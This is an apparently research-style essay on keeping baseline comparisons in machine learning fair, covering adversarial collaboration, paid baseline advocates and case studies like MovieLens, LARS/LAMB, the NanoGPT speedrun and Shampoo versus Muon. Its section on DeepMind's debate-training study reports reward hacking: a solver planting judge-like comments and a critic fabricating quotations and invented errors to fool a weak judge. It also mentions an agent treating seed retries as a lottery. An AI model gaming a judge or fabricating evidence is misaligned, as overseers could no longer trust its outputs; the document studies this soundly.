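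This protection fails when exposing a problem would help neither side. Suppose some of the test photographs also appear in the training data. Both methods then score higher than they should, and neither side gains by pointing this out if its own score would fall. Or suppose the task is so easy that both methods score near the maximum, so their scores are poor evidence of how they would compare on harder tasks. Neither the proposer nor the advocate gains by finding a better task. The referee has to look for such problems itself or hire somebody with no stake in either method.

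### Adversarial collaboration

Scientists who disagree sometimes test their views together, in what psychologists call an adversarial collaboration. They agree in advance on an experiment that would distinguish their predictions, often with help from a neutral arbiter. In 1988, Latham, Erez and Locke published jointly designed experiments on a dispute between Latham and Erez about whether people should take part in setting their own goals. In 2001, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman published another collaboration, with Mellers as arbiter. They tested whether people still make the error of judging a combination, such as "bank teller and feminist", as more likely than "bank teller" alone when the question asks about frequencies.

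Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. They contacted 87 authors and participants from 18 projects, and 29 scholars from 13 projects replied. Most had been adversaries, and three had been arbiters. Most said the collaboration was harder than their usual projects but of higher quality, and none said the quality was lower. When asked about conflict, they most often said there had been none. Twenty-seven of the 29 said they would do it again, nine of them with reservations.

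These answers probably make the method look better than it is. Every respondent came from a project that had reached publication or was close to it, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Participants also judged the quality of their own work. A referee who set up a hundred baseline comparisons would presumably get some uncooperative pairs, and the survey doesn't show how many to expect.

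The adversaries did not often give up their positions. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and the rest said it was complicated. Five complained that their opponent had not changed enough given the results, but nobody said the results fitted the opponent's view better than their own. Isch and colleagues know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted a thorough defeat. A referee should therefore not expect the proposer and the advocate to agree on who won, and should set the scoring rule beforehand and publish the result whether or not they accept it.

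Joint design did help uncover choices that each team had made without noticing. One scholar reported that their own team's analytical decision had partly caused a drastic contradiction with an existing model. The arbiters could compare the experiments that each team would have run alone, and they saw that different choices could have led to confident but contradictory results. In machine learning, the length of the training schedule is one such choice. The proposer may pick a short schedule because earlier papers did, while an advocate would point out that the baseline needs a longer one. They should have this argument before either starts tuning.

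Several practices from these projects would carry over to baseline comparisons. Participants recommended starting with a written, almost contractual agreement, and in one project both sides had promised to publish whichever model the data supported. One team left the analysis to a neutral co-author. One arbiter hid the experimental conditions from herself until she had analysed the data and written up the results. A referee could similarly avoid knowing which files belong to the baseline. Arbiters spent a lot of time chasing busy people and sometimes moved the two sides into separate email threads. The referee would have less of this work if the proposer and advocate were AI agents.

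Some participants doubted the format, and one objected that it encourages people to think an argument has only two sides. Isch and colleagues partly agree, because many theories in social science hold in some circumstances and fail in others. They cite Debrouwere and Rosseel (2022) for the view that a single crucial experiment can rarely settle which theory is right. How well many machine learning methods work also depends on the circumstances. For instance, the new optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested had a larger lead over AdamW on small models than on large ones. An advocate and a proposer who agreed to test only small models could run a fair comparison and still mislead readers who train large ones.

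People who expect to lose may also refuse to take part. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting someone close to a theory's main supporters instead of the supporters themselves. A baseline's inventor may not want to defend a method that everyone expects to lose, but one of the inventor's former students or a frequent user of the method might know it nearly as well. If nobody who believes in the baseline will defend it, the referee has to assign the job.

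### Borrowing rules from red teams

Security teams have long used red teams, which attack an organization's own systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. An advocate tests a claimed margin in a similar way, but by strengthening the baseline rather than attacking the new method. Red teams have independence, access, a written scope and a duty to report, which seem useful for an advocate too.

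Independence is hardest to arrange inside a company. If the proposer and the advocate report to the same manager, and that manager hopes to announce the new method, the advocate may care more about their career than about the referee's bonus. The advocate should report to someone who gains nothing from the new method's margin over the baseline. An outside team doesn't have this manager, but it may still hope for more work from the company, so it should be paid its fee whatever the result.

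The advocate should also be able to read the shared training code, because a fault in that code can worsen the baseline's performance under every configuration. It should have the same kind of hardware and the same data documentation as the proposer.

To protect both sides, a written scope should state what the advocate may change and which shared machines it may use, and should forbid the advocate from interfering with the proposer's runs. Without a scope, the advocate can claim that almost any improvement is still part of the baseline, while the proposer can dismiss it as a new method.

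The duty to report is meant to stop the advocate from hiding faults, but it is hard to enforce because the referee cannot easily tell whether the advocate noticed one. A reward for reporting can help. Suppose a fault in the shared code raises the baseline's score by 1.5 points and the advocate earns 1 unit per point. A bounty of 2 units for any confirmed fault more than covers the 1.5 units the advocate loses by reporting this one. If the referee alone writes the shared code, neither side can plant faults to collect the bounty. The advocate should also hand over its full log, including failed runs, so that the referee can check how often the winning configuration fails under a different seed.

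### Does an assigned opponent help?

A devil's advocate argues a position because it is their job, while a genuine dissenter believes it. The scholars in the survey by Isch and colleagues mostly had real disagreements, often because their teams had published conflicting results. An assigned advocate may think the baseline is obsolete and stop at the first respectable score, where a believer would suspect that something was still wrong. Rewarding the advocate for the baseline's measured score makes this less of a worry than in a debate, because the referee doesn't have to find the advocate convincing. But a reward can't give the advocate the years of experience that often come with believing in a method.

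A training experiment at Google DeepMind gives some evidence about assigned roles for AI models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution by voting eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was r, the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which wrote a short attack on the solution before the judge voted. The critic's reward was 1 − r.

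The researchers told the critic either to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws, or to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, the critic behaved the same way under both instructions. It rarely conceded that a solution was right and often complained about ambiguous wording in the problem. Training also overrode an instruction for the solver to give wrong answers, and the solver's accuracy rose to nearly the usual peak. But an instruction to mislead a deliberately weakened judge did have a lasting effect. The critic kept inventing errors, and training did not correct this because the judge kept accepting them. It therefore seems unwise to reward an AI advocate with B − N and rely on an instruction to make it leave the new method alone.

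### Two experiments with opposed models

The DeepMind experiment mainly tested whether a critic could prevent reward hacking, where a model learns to please the judge without doing the task better. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Partway through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments written as if by the judge or the critic. With a critic that had to keep its attacks short, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A solver trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with a weak judge and training on the correct answers.

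The critic may not account for all of the improvement. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three-quarters and used only about half of each batch to train the solver to write solutions. Slower learning alone could have delayed the reward hacking. It less obviously explains the higher peak, although the researchers say they do not know exactly what caused that.

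Their critic also caused problems. With no length limit, it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers limited it to 50 to 150 words, which stopped this but left it less room to explain subtle errors. When they weakened the judge, the critic fabricated quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply helped the judge, though the solver then resorted to capital letters and accusations. Using a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than using none, and possibly worse.

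A smaller experiment in law found no benefit from opposition. In *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, Miseong Shawn Kim (2026) trained a model to write legal arguments. The model earned rewards for citing real authorities, covering the required legal elements and following the right format, all of which were checked automatically. In the competitive version, a frozen copy of the model, updated periodically, attacked each argument, and the model earned an extra reward if the argument survived. Citations were checked on both sides, so neither could win by inventing a case. The comparison run had no opponent but used the same setup and a similar amount of computing.

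An independent judge model then compared arguments from the two versions without knowing which was which. The competitive version won 28 times, lost 29 times and tied nine times. Kim suspected that the opponent had been too weak and ran a second trial with an opponent that improved every round. Each version won 32 times, with two ties. An early test on 18 cases had suggested that competition made arguments about 29% more robust to attack, but the advantage disappeared when Kim extended the test to 29 cases.

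These tests are too small to rule out a useful effect. With 28 wins in 57 decided comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the true win rate runs from about 36% to 62%. Kim describes the study as an underpowered pilot. The extra reward was also faulty. It was meant to fall when the opponent undermined the model's citations, but it counted only authorities that appeared in a reference answer. A good opponent cites cases for the other side, which were not in the reference answer, so the attack had almost no effect on the reward. Kim switched to blind comparisons of the finished arguments to get around this, but the model had already trained on the faulty reward.

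The two studies probably disagree mainly because their comparison runs were so different. At DeepMind, only a weak, easily fooled judge graded the solver that had no critic, and the critic supplied information the judge lacked. In the legal study, an automatic checker already rewarded the model that had no opponent, which left the opponent less to correct. The faulty reward and small samples may also have hidden some benefit. DeepMind used larger experiments and a critic that learned alongside the solver, whereas Kim's opponent was a frozen copy between updates. These differences make it impossible to say how much of the disagreement the checker alone explains.

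A baseline comparison is closer to the legal study in this respect, because the referee can measure both scores without asking a judge which method sounds better. In the DeepMind results, checking the answers directly also worked better than adding a critic, which suggests that measurement helps more than opposition where both are possible. But the solver trained on correct answers had a much larger gap between its reward on training problems and on new ones than the solvers with a judge. A tuner can similarly overfit to validation scores.

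Both experiments gave the opponent the job of attacking someone else's work. A baseline's advocate has to improve its own method, and could do that well without writing a critique. Neither study tested whether a tuner with a separate reward tunes better than a neutral one. But the DeepMind findings are directly relevant if the referee uses language models to judge disputes, such as whether a changed baseline still counts as the same baseline. The referee should limit the length of each side's submission, allow a reply, and settle whatever it can by measurement.

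## What happened when people had a reason to make the old method win?

Researchers have sometimes had reasons to get the best out of an old method even when nobody paid them to advocate for it. Some wanted to check whether a field had really progressed, and others were competing for a prize that any method could win. Their results show how far a motivated tuner can raise a baseline, although none of them worked under exactly the arrangement proposed here.

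### Film ratings

MovieLens 10M contains about ten million film ratings. In the usual test, researchers hide a random tenth of the ratings, predict them from the rest and report the root mean square error (RMSE), roughly the typical distance between a predicted and an actual rating. Lower is better, so a weak baseline is one whose error is too high. Over five years, a series of conference papers reported that new methods clearly beat older ones.

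Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) reran the older baselines in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*. Their main baseline was matrix factorization, which describes each viewer and each film by a list of numbers and predicts a high rating when the two lists match well. A common way to find the numbers is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the error. A Bayesian version draws many plausible sets of numbers and averages their predictions.

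The published scores already looked odd. Two papers had reported errors of 0.8256 and 0.803 for what was essentially the same SGD method. That gap of about 0.023 was larger than the new methods' whole improvement between 2013 and 2017, which was about 0.018. The rerun gave much lower errors:

| Method | Error reported in earlier papers | Error in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization with SGD | 0.8256 and 0.803 | 0.7720 |
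| Bayesian matrix factorization | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| MRMA, the best newer method | 0.7634 | not rerun |

Bayesian matrix factorization had ranked near the bottom and now tied with the best published method, at an error of 0.7633. The team then added information that Netflix contestants had found useful a decade earlier, such as the date of each rating and which other films a viewer had rated, and reduced the error to 0.7485. But these additions changed the model as well as its settings. They also gave the model information about which films each viewer had rated in the test set, though not the ratings themselves, and removing this information made the results slightly worse. The earlier score of 0.7633 is therefore a better measure of what careful setup alone can do.

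The team did not need a large search to get this result. For the Bayesian version, they kept the software's default starting values and mostly made the lists longer and drew more samples. For SGD, they tried eight configurations, combining four strengths of regularization (a penalty on large numbers) with two learning rates, and compared them on 5% of the training data. The higher learning rate did better, so a wider grid might have improved the result further. They took the ranges from settings that had worked in the Netflix contest, and eight trials within them gave better results than whatever searches the earlier authors had run elsewhere.

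Rendle and colleagues list nine results from the earlier papers where authors used somebody else's method as a baseline, and eleven where inventors ran their own method. All eleven inventors' results are better than all nine baseline results. The rerun shows that this gap wasn't real progress for matrix factorization, though some of the gap for other methods could have been, since the baselines were mostly older.

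The problem had gone unnoticed despite standard safeguards. The papers included searches over settings and tests of statistical significance, and one gave a standard deviation of only 0.0004 for its Bayesian baseline. The rerun improved the usual figure for that method by 0.056, about 140 times that standard deviation. Such a standard deviation measures how much a score varies under one setup, so it can be tiny even if the setup is bad.

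### The Netflix Prize

In the Netflix Prize, teams competed to predict film ratings with 10% less error than Netflix's own recommender, and one team did so after about three years. Teams tested their methods on a "probe" set whose ratings they could see. Netflix kept the ratings in another set hidden. It published each team's error on half of that set, called the "quiz" set, and used the other half to pick the winner. Quiz errors are usually about 0.007 lower than probe errors, because a team can add the probe ratings to its training data before predicting the quiz set. Probe and quiz scores should therefore be tracked separately over time.

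On the probe set, early versions of plain matrix factorization had errors of about 0.94 and 0.93. Contestants at a 2007 workshop reported errors as low as 0.9190, and a later version from the team Pragmatic Theory reached 0.9156. On the quiz set, a contestant at the same workshop reported 0.9094, and the lowest error that Rendle and colleagues list is 0.8985. This supposedly simple method therefore improved by 0.011 on the quiz set, slightly more than the contest's leading entry, a blend of many models, improved between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes. Some of the improvement in matrix factorization came from changes to the training algorithm rather than better settings.

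Rendle and colleagues attribute the contrast with MovieLens to incentives. A Netflix team benefited from lowering its error by any method, and improving a known one was the safest way to do it. Researchers who used MovieLens needed a novel method to publish, so they gained little by improving an old one.

The explanation is plausible, but two benchmarks are not enough to establish it. The Netflix contest also attracted far more effort and gave teams a public leaderboard to learn from. The prize accounts for some of this, but a popular contest with a smaller prize might have done as well.

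Expertise could also explain the MovieLens rerun. Rendle had written the software the team used, and Koren had written up one of the winning Netflix solutions. They knew which settings to try, and they suspect that non-experts often leave important settings out of their searches, such as whether to centre or shuffle the data first. Their knowledge came largely from the Netflix contest. A reward for tuning may therefore work partly by helping people build expertise in a method over years, and a newly hired advocate would have the reward without that experience.

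The comparison also used the new methods' published scores, and Rendle and colleagues admit that retuning might have improved those too. The tie shows that the published margins were unreliable, but it doesn't show whether the newer methods are better when well tuned.

Like an advocate, a Netflix Prize team had money to win and a hidden test to pass. But nobody had the job of defending matrix factorization against a rival, and nobody limited how much effort a team could put in. Each winning entry combined dozens of models, so tuning one of them helped only if it improved the combination. Rendle's team did defend an old method against new ones, but without a fee, an opponent to answer them or a common limit on effort.

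### LARS and LAMB

A large batch lets more processors share the work of each training update, but it leaves fewer updates for a given amount of data. LARS and LAMB are optimizers designed for large batches. LARS modifies momentum, a standard method that carries over part of each previous update, by rescaling each layer's update separately. LAMB does the same for Adam, the optimizer AdamW is based on. Both became popular, and LAMB's inventors claimed that Adam could not match it at batch sizes above 16,384.

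The LARS optimizer owed part of its reputation to MLPerf, a contest for training systems. One of its tasks is to train ResNet-50, an image classifier, to 75.9% validation accuracy as quickly as possible. Entrants in the main division could use either momentum or LARS and could tune only some of the settings. The winners used LARS two years running. Many people had tuned LARS to compete, but hardly anyone had a reason to find out whether an older optimizer could match it, because the contest was meant to compare computer systems.

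In *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021), Nado, Shallue and colleagues tried to match LARS with Nesterov momentum, a 1983 variant of momentum. They trained each configuration 50 times, using 2,512 updates at a batch size of 32,768. LARS, with its published settings, and Nesterov momentum both had a median accuracy of 75.97%. LARS reached the target accuracy in 35 runs and Nesterov momentum in 34.

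The first round of the search behind this result alone took 251 trials, and the team redesigned the search space between rounds. They also read the published LARS code and found several helpful details that were not part of LARS itself, such as leaving some parameters out of the regularization. Undoing any one of four such details lowered the accuracy of Nesterov momentum by 0.1 to 0.3 points, enough to miss the target. An advocate who could not see the proposer's code would have had to rediscover these details.

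In a smaller experiment, the team ran each optimizer with its own warmup and with the other's, keeping the other settings fixed. With the LARS warmup, which raises the learning rate at a steady pace, LARS led by 75.97% to 75.79%. With the Nesterov warmup, which raises it slowly at first and then faster, Nesterov momentum led by 75.92% to 75.69%. Anyone choosing a single warmup for both optimizers would therefore also have decided which one won.

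The two methods appear to perform equally well partly because the team set out to match LARS and stopped tuning once it had. An advocate paid a bonus for matching the other method would have a similar reason to stop there. The team says that more tuning would probably improve either optimizer, and it does not claim that either is better.

They ran a more equal comparison in a separate test with 6,000 updates and a simpler learning-rate schedule. They tuned the same two settings for every optimizer, with at least 50 trials over a wide range and 25 over a narrower one. LARS had a slightly higher median accuracy than Nesterov momentum, 76.9% against 76.7%. With more time to train, several optimizers passed the old target after little tuning, so the need for precise settings came largely from the tight limit on updates.

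The team also retested the claim about Adam on BERT-Large, a language model. They scored each trained model by F1, a measure of how well its answers to reading questions overlap with the correct ones:

| Batch size | Updates | LAMB, as its inventors reported | Adam, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 15,625 | 91.48 | 91.58 |
| 65,536, then 32,768 | 8,599 | 90.58 | 91.04 |
| 65,536 | 7,818 | none | 90.46 |

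At the smallest batch size, Adam also had a lower pretraining loss than LAMB, 1.277 against 1.342. At the largest batch size, Adam came within 0.12 F1 points of LAMB's mixed-batch score with 9% fewer updates. Most of the training phases needed no more than 30 random trials, though one took 130. The F1 scores for LAMB are the published ones, so, as with MovieLens, only one side received fresh tuning.

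Tuning was probably not the only reason the Adam baseline improved. The earlier baseline had used the official BERT code, which left out a standard correction to Adam's first updates. The code also wrongly applied the learning-rate decay during warmup, so the rate dropped suddenly when warmup ended. Nado and colleagues found this second fault in more than 3,000 copies of the code on GitHub. An advocate for Adam who could change only the settings might not have fixed either fault, even after weeks of tuning.

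In this project, as in the proposal, a separate party worked hard on the old method and tested a specific claim against it. But nobody was paid for the baseline's score, no opponent had a chance to reply, and there was no deadline. The main ImageNet comparison also had no common tuning budget. Nado and colleagues blame a research culture that overvalues new methods. They wanted contests in which entrants would not fully know the test tasks in advance, as in the later AlgoPerf benchmark.

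The MovieLens and LAMB cases show that retuning a baseline can produce large gains, but a referee can't infer from them how often to expect such gains, because retuning that overturns a known result is easier to publish.

### When the record is the baseline

A contest can offer the reward that academic publishing lacks. Keller Jordan's *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024) set up the NanoGPT speedrun, in which entrants compete to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 in the shortest time on eight H100 processors. They may change almost anything except the text the model sees, and they must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target.

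Jordan argues that a popular contest of this kind corrects weak baselines by itself. varunneal, writing about later improvements to Muon, quotes him as saying, "I only trust speedruns." In such a contest, a new method has to beat the current record, which other people have already worked to improve. If it wins only because the old method was badly tuned, anyone can put the old method back, tune it properly and take the record. Readers then don't have to trust the inventor's own baseline, as long as someone who can tune the old method wants the record. The reward is recognition, and Jordan offers to publicize new records himself.

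His main example is Muon, an optimizer he helped invent. In October 2024 it cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, and a week later an improved version cut it to 22.3. Muon adds at most 2% to training time, so anyone who got AdamW to reach the target in as few steps could have set a record by switching back, but nobody managed to. He reported that the next dozen records, set by seven different researchers, all still used Muon.

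The contest rewards tuning. Jordan set the AdamW record in June 2024 by tuning the learning rate and adding rotary embeddings, a newer way of representing word order. These changes cut the time from 45 minutes to 31.4, a larger reduction than Muon made when it was introduced. Later contestants set records by lowering a cap on the model's outputs or reducing the batch size, changes that a journal would be unlikely to publish as new methods.

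But beating that record was a weak test of Muon. The record had stood for four months, and Jordan had set it himself, so the proposer had tuned the baseline, much as in an ordinary paper. Jordan's name is also on every record from the second to the tenth. Most of the evidence from other people's attempts came later.

Putting AdamW back is also hard because each new record keeps the changes that worked with Muon. Those changes may not suit AdamW, just as the LARS warmup did not suit Nesterov momentum. A supporter of AdamW has to retune all of them and gets nothing unless the result beats the current record.

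Rupesh Srivastava (2025), in *modded-nanoGPT-remixed*, showed that AdamW could still get much faster. Its best time on the record list was about 31 minutes. He took standard improvements from the contest's history, left out the more unusual ones and tuned the result. AdamW then needed 10 minutes 15 seconds and Muon 6 minutes 7 seconds. Most of AdamW's improvement probably came from the newer model design rather than from its own settings, but nobody in the contest had a reason to find out how fast AdamW could be once it was far behind. Under a payment of B − B0, an advocate would have earned a large reward for saving those 21 minutes, even though AdamW still lost.

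Muon kept its lead over the strengthened baseline. By Srivastava's times, it was 1.7 times as fast as AdamW, compared with about 1.3 times when it first took the record. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, and his models differed in more than the optimizer. The Muon version capped its outputs, while the AdamW version used the same parameters for reading and predicting words. He lacked the computing power to tune these differences away. Wen and colleagues measured a smaller lead over tuned AdamW at about this model size, and a still smaller one on larger models.

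The record list therefore shows fairly reliably whether Muon beats AdamW in this contest, but is a poor guide to the margin. A referee who needs the margin would still have to get someone to tune AdamW.

The speedrun resembles using a paid advocate more than the MovieLens and LARS studies do, because it has a standing reward and any entrant can respond to any other. But no one is responsible for the old method and there is no deadline. The rules also limit only the final training run, not the search before it, so a team with thousands of processor-hours can compete against someone working at weekends.

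### What later records show

Half a year of little progress on a record is poor evidence that a baseline is close to the best it can do. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the speedrun record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within about three months. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported a drop from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, which he credited to the company Recursive's work on using AI to improve AI. Many of these gains came from new ideas, so they do not mean that the older methods could have been tuned to do better.

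A newer track of the contest fixes the model and the data, so contestants compete on the optimizer alone. The goal is to reach a target loss in the fewest steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two AI agents, Codex and Claude Code, worked on this track for two weeks, making about 10,000 runs and using about 14,000 hours of processor time. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, against a human record of 2,990.

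The agents were good at trying many settings and combining published methods, but they failed to improve the record when their instructions required original ideas. At first they aimed only to beat the starting figure of 3,500 steps. The staff had to tell them to keep improving on each new record, although the agents' written instructions already said so.

Both agents tended to add components and seldom tested whether the old ones still helped. After Claude did a thorough round of removing components and retuning the rest, its record improved by about 20 steps, because some of the removed components had been making it worse. A record can therefore include mistakes that nobody has an immediate reason to look for, and anyone who used it as the baseline would inherit them.

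The agents also sometimes abandoned a new optimizer after adjusting its special settings without first retuning the learning rate. Prime Intellect thinks they therefore gave up too early on some promising methods, such as Shampoo and SOAP in the first round. In the final round, both agents' best combinations included SOAP. A contest that starts from a highly tuned record can thus reverse the usual bias, because the old method is at its best and the new one is barely tuned. The same could happen if a well-paid advocate for the old method faced a proposer with little time or computing power.

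## How much may the baseline's advocate change?

The referee wants to know how good one particular method is, so they have to decide which changes to the baseline still count as tuning. This differs from a contest to set a record, where entrants may combine methods freely because it hardly matters what the winning entry is called. An advocate who may change anything can copy the new method's idea into the baseline and cut the margin to zero, but one who may change only a few settings may leave the baseline weak.

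### Is it still Shampoo?

Optimizer researchers argued about this publicly in June 2026, in the context of the NanoGPT speedrun's optimizer track, where the entry that needs the fewest training steps wins. *Leaderboard*, a record page for AI agents working on the same task, lists Jordan's starting points from April 2026 as 5,625 steps for AdamW and 3,600 or 3,500 for Muon, depending on its settings. By June, the benchmark's official tuned version of Muon needed 3,325. Contestants had already got below 3,000 by adding components to Muon, but the dispute was about plain Muon.

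Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, is a close relative of Muon. For each weight matrix, training produces a gradient G, a matrix of the same shape that describes how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. Shampoo keeps two running sums over past steps, L of GGᵀ and R of GᵀG, and moves the weights along

L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)

Now suppose that Shampoo forgets every step but the current one. Write G as UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate (or reflect) and Σ holds the amounts of stretching. Then L is UΣ²Uᵀ and R is VΣ²Vᵀ, and the update becomes

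(UΣ^(−1/2)Uᵀ)(UΣVᵀ)(VΣ^(−1/2)Vᵀ) = UVᵀ

Muon also computes an approximation of UVᵀ, but from a running average of gradients. Shampoo with its memory switched off is therefore nearly the same as Muon, and some researchers asked whether Muon was just Shampoo under another name.

Rohan Anil, who had earlier helped adapt Shampoo to large networks, got Shampoo to reach the target loss in 3,325 steps, the same as Muon. His run used an undocumented code flag to keep training stable. Jordan doubted that Shampoo with this flag was still "vanilla" Shampoo. Konstantin Mishchenko, another optimization researcher, then retuned Muon to reach the target in 3,250 steps.

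Muon's lead over Shampoo thus grew from zero to 75 steps, or 2.3%, although nobody had changed how Muon works. Most of Mishchenko's gain came from changing AdamW's settings. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) explains that the benchmark's "Muon" baseline applies Muon only to the weight matrices inside the transformer blocks. AdamW trains the rest, including the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) and the output layer. If Anil's run also used AdamW for those parameters, the new settings would probably have helped Shampoo too. The 75 steps are therefore weak evidence that Muon is the better optimizer.

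The retuning made later comparisons stricter. *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* (2026) tested a new optimizer, HyMUON, against ten public runs of a Muon baseline tuned for 3,250 steps, apparently the retuned one. HyMUON reached a similar loss in 3,200 steps, a saving of 1.5%. The saving would have been 3.8% against the 3,325-step baseline and 8.6% against April's best Muon. The modified Muon of Wen and colleagues, which holds the size of each weight matrix fixed, needed 3,325 steps on this track, so the retuned plain version now beats it. But the modified version might also improve with the new AdamW settings.

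### From settings to added components

Even changes to numerical settings, which seem the safest to allow an advocate, can make a baseline nearly the same as another method. Mishchenko's retuning mostly changed numerical settings. The setting that controls how long past gradients affect Shampoo's updates can turn it into something close to Muon, much as Adam can behave like simpler optimizers at extreme settings. A referee who wants to keep Shampoo and Muon distinct has to limit the range of that setting, but has no reason to if the aim is only to learn what a user of the Shampoo code could achieve.

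A method's name doesn't fully determine what the code does. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) sums up the June dispute by saying that momentum, accumulation of past gradients and implementation decide how such an optimizer behaves, so it documents the implementation it used. *DASH*, by Modoranu, Zmushko and colleagues, reports that a variant of Shampoo won the AlgoPerf competition for training algorithms, and presents its own version, which computes the inverse roots faster. An opponent who insists on the 2018 version of Shampoo may be asking for one that few people would choose today.

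Options already in the code are a harder case. Anyone who read the code closely enough could find Anil's flag, but someone who relied on the documentation could not. The flag should count if readers want to know what an expert can get out of Shampoo, but not if they want to know what they would get by following the documentation.

The flag might also count as a bug fix. Inverse roots greatly magnify the smallest values in a matrix, so small rounding errors can ruin a Shampoo update. A referee could test this by running Shampoo without the flag at higher numerical precision. If training became stable and reached the same loss as with the flag, the flag would only be helping the computer follow Shampoo's formula accurately. If the flag still made a difference, it would probably be changing the formula. The faults that held back AdamW in the Sophia comparison and Adam in the BERT code are more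 clearly bugs, because shuffling the text properly or repairing a warmup doesn't create a new optimizer.

Schedules and initial parameters are often not specific to either method. Prime Intellect reports that its agents set a learning-rate schedule of 3,050 steps for a run that reached the target at about step 2,920, while the learning rate was still falling. One of Claude's earlier entries scaled the initial embeddings by 0.7. Both tricks could also be tried with Shampoo or AdamW. If an advocate finds such a trick, the referee should also test it on the new method, because otherwise the margin will partly reflect who found the trick first.

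Adding a component changes a method the most. Wen and colleagues combined Adam with their rule for fixing the size of the weight matrices and reached the target in 4,875 steps, 750 fewer than April's AdamW. An advocate for AdamW could submit this version and cut the baseline's steps by 13%. That would be useful to people willing to change their optimizer, but people who use AdamW wouldn't learn how much better their existing method could be.

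### Three possible rules

The referee could freeze one version of the baseline's code and let the advocate change any setting it exposes. It could allow only options that the documentation describes. Or it could allow any change that would be equally open to the new method. The three rules treat the changes above quite differently:

| Change | Fixed code version | Documented options only | Equally open to the new method |
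|---|---|---|---|
| New AdamW settings for Muon | Yes | Yes | Yes, for both |
| Shampoo's stability flag | If that version includes it | No | If the proposer may use similar safeguards |
| Repairing a shuffling fault | No | No | Yes, for both |
| A schedule longer than the run | If the code has a setting for it | If documented | Yes, for both |
| Fixing the size of weight matrices | No | No | Yes, unless it is the new idea being tested |

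A rule that the advocate may not change the baseline's code is the easiest to enforce, because the referee only has to compare the submitted files with the original. But it also preserves every fault in the code, such as the one in the BERT warmup.

Restricting the advocate to documented options gives readers a baseline they can reproduce without special knowledge. However, the rule favours methods whose developers had time to write a manual over old research code, which often has hardly any documentation. It would also prevent an expert advocate from using much of what they know, and that knowledge is one of the main reasons to hire an expert.

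The third rule seems fairest, because the proposer can usually change the new method's code at will. It needs an exception, though, because an advocate who may use everything the proposer uses could also adopt the proposer's idea, which would make the two methods the same. The proposer should therefore name the claimed contribution before tuning starts, and the advocate may then borrow anything else. In a test of Muon against AdamW, the advocate could not orthogonalize the updates (replace G with UVᵀ) but could use a better schedule or initialization.

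The proposer could abuse this exception by claiming too much. A team that lists its learning-rate schedule as part of the contribution prevents the advocate from borrowing it. The referee can then test the new method with the baseline's schedule. If most of the margin disappears, most of the gain came from the schedule.

The referee can also publish two scores for the baseline, one with only its documented settings tuned and one with all the permitted changes, so it doesn't have to settle every argument about names. In the Shampoo dispute, the referee could have reported the step count with and without the flag and let each side keep its own view of what "vanilla" means.

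### Lucky seeds

Even under a sensible rule, an advocate can raise the baseline's score without improving the baseline, most simply by trying many seeds and submitting the best run. The ten public runs of the 3,250-step Muon baseline had an average loss of 3.27866 and a standard deviation of 0.00134. The best of ten such runs would, on average, have a loss about 0.002 below the mean. HyMUON's average loss was only 0.00034 below Muon's, so picking the best seed could easily reverse the result.

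The speedrun community calls this seed hacking and requires submissions to pass a noise threshold. On *Leaderboard*, a single run must reach a loss below 3.275, although the target is 3.28. With the standard deviation above, a configuration whose true average is exactly 3.28 would pass about once in 10,000 attempts. That is strict for somebody who makes a hundred runs, but less so for Prime Intellect's agents, which made about 10,000.

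For several runs, the page prints its rule in a form that even an average above the target would satisfy. The version that agrees with the rule for a single run is

(3.28 − μ)√n > 0.005

where μ is the average loss over n runs. Ten runs would then need an average below about 3.2784, and the Muon baseline, at 3.27866, would narrowly miss. Yet its average is 3.2 standard errors below the target, which is enough to pass an ordinary test at the 1% level. Two reasonable thresholds can therefore disagree about the same ten runs, so the referee should choose one before seeing any.

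A 1% test also limits the chance of a lucky pass to 1% only for a single attempt. If an advocate submits fifty configurations that all have a true average of 3.28, the chance that at least one passes is about 39%. Claude noted the same temptation in one of its work logs from the Prime Intellect project, where it described trying new seeds for a borderline configuration as a lottery and wrote that the noise threshold had blocked the result.

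Luck can also bias an average over seeds if it includes the seed used for tuning. *Accelerating Muon with Spectral Residual Correction* (2026) chooses settings on seed 42 and then reports the mean over seeds 42, 43 and 44. If a tuner picked the best of thirty equally good configurations on one seed, that seed's loss would be too low by about 0.0027, assuming the same standard deviation as above. Averaging with two fresh seeds would reduce the error to about 0.0009. The errors largely cancel if both methods had the same number of trials, but otherwise they favour the method with more. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* avoids this bias by testing the chosen optimizer on two seeds not used in the search, though two runs still leave a lot of noise.

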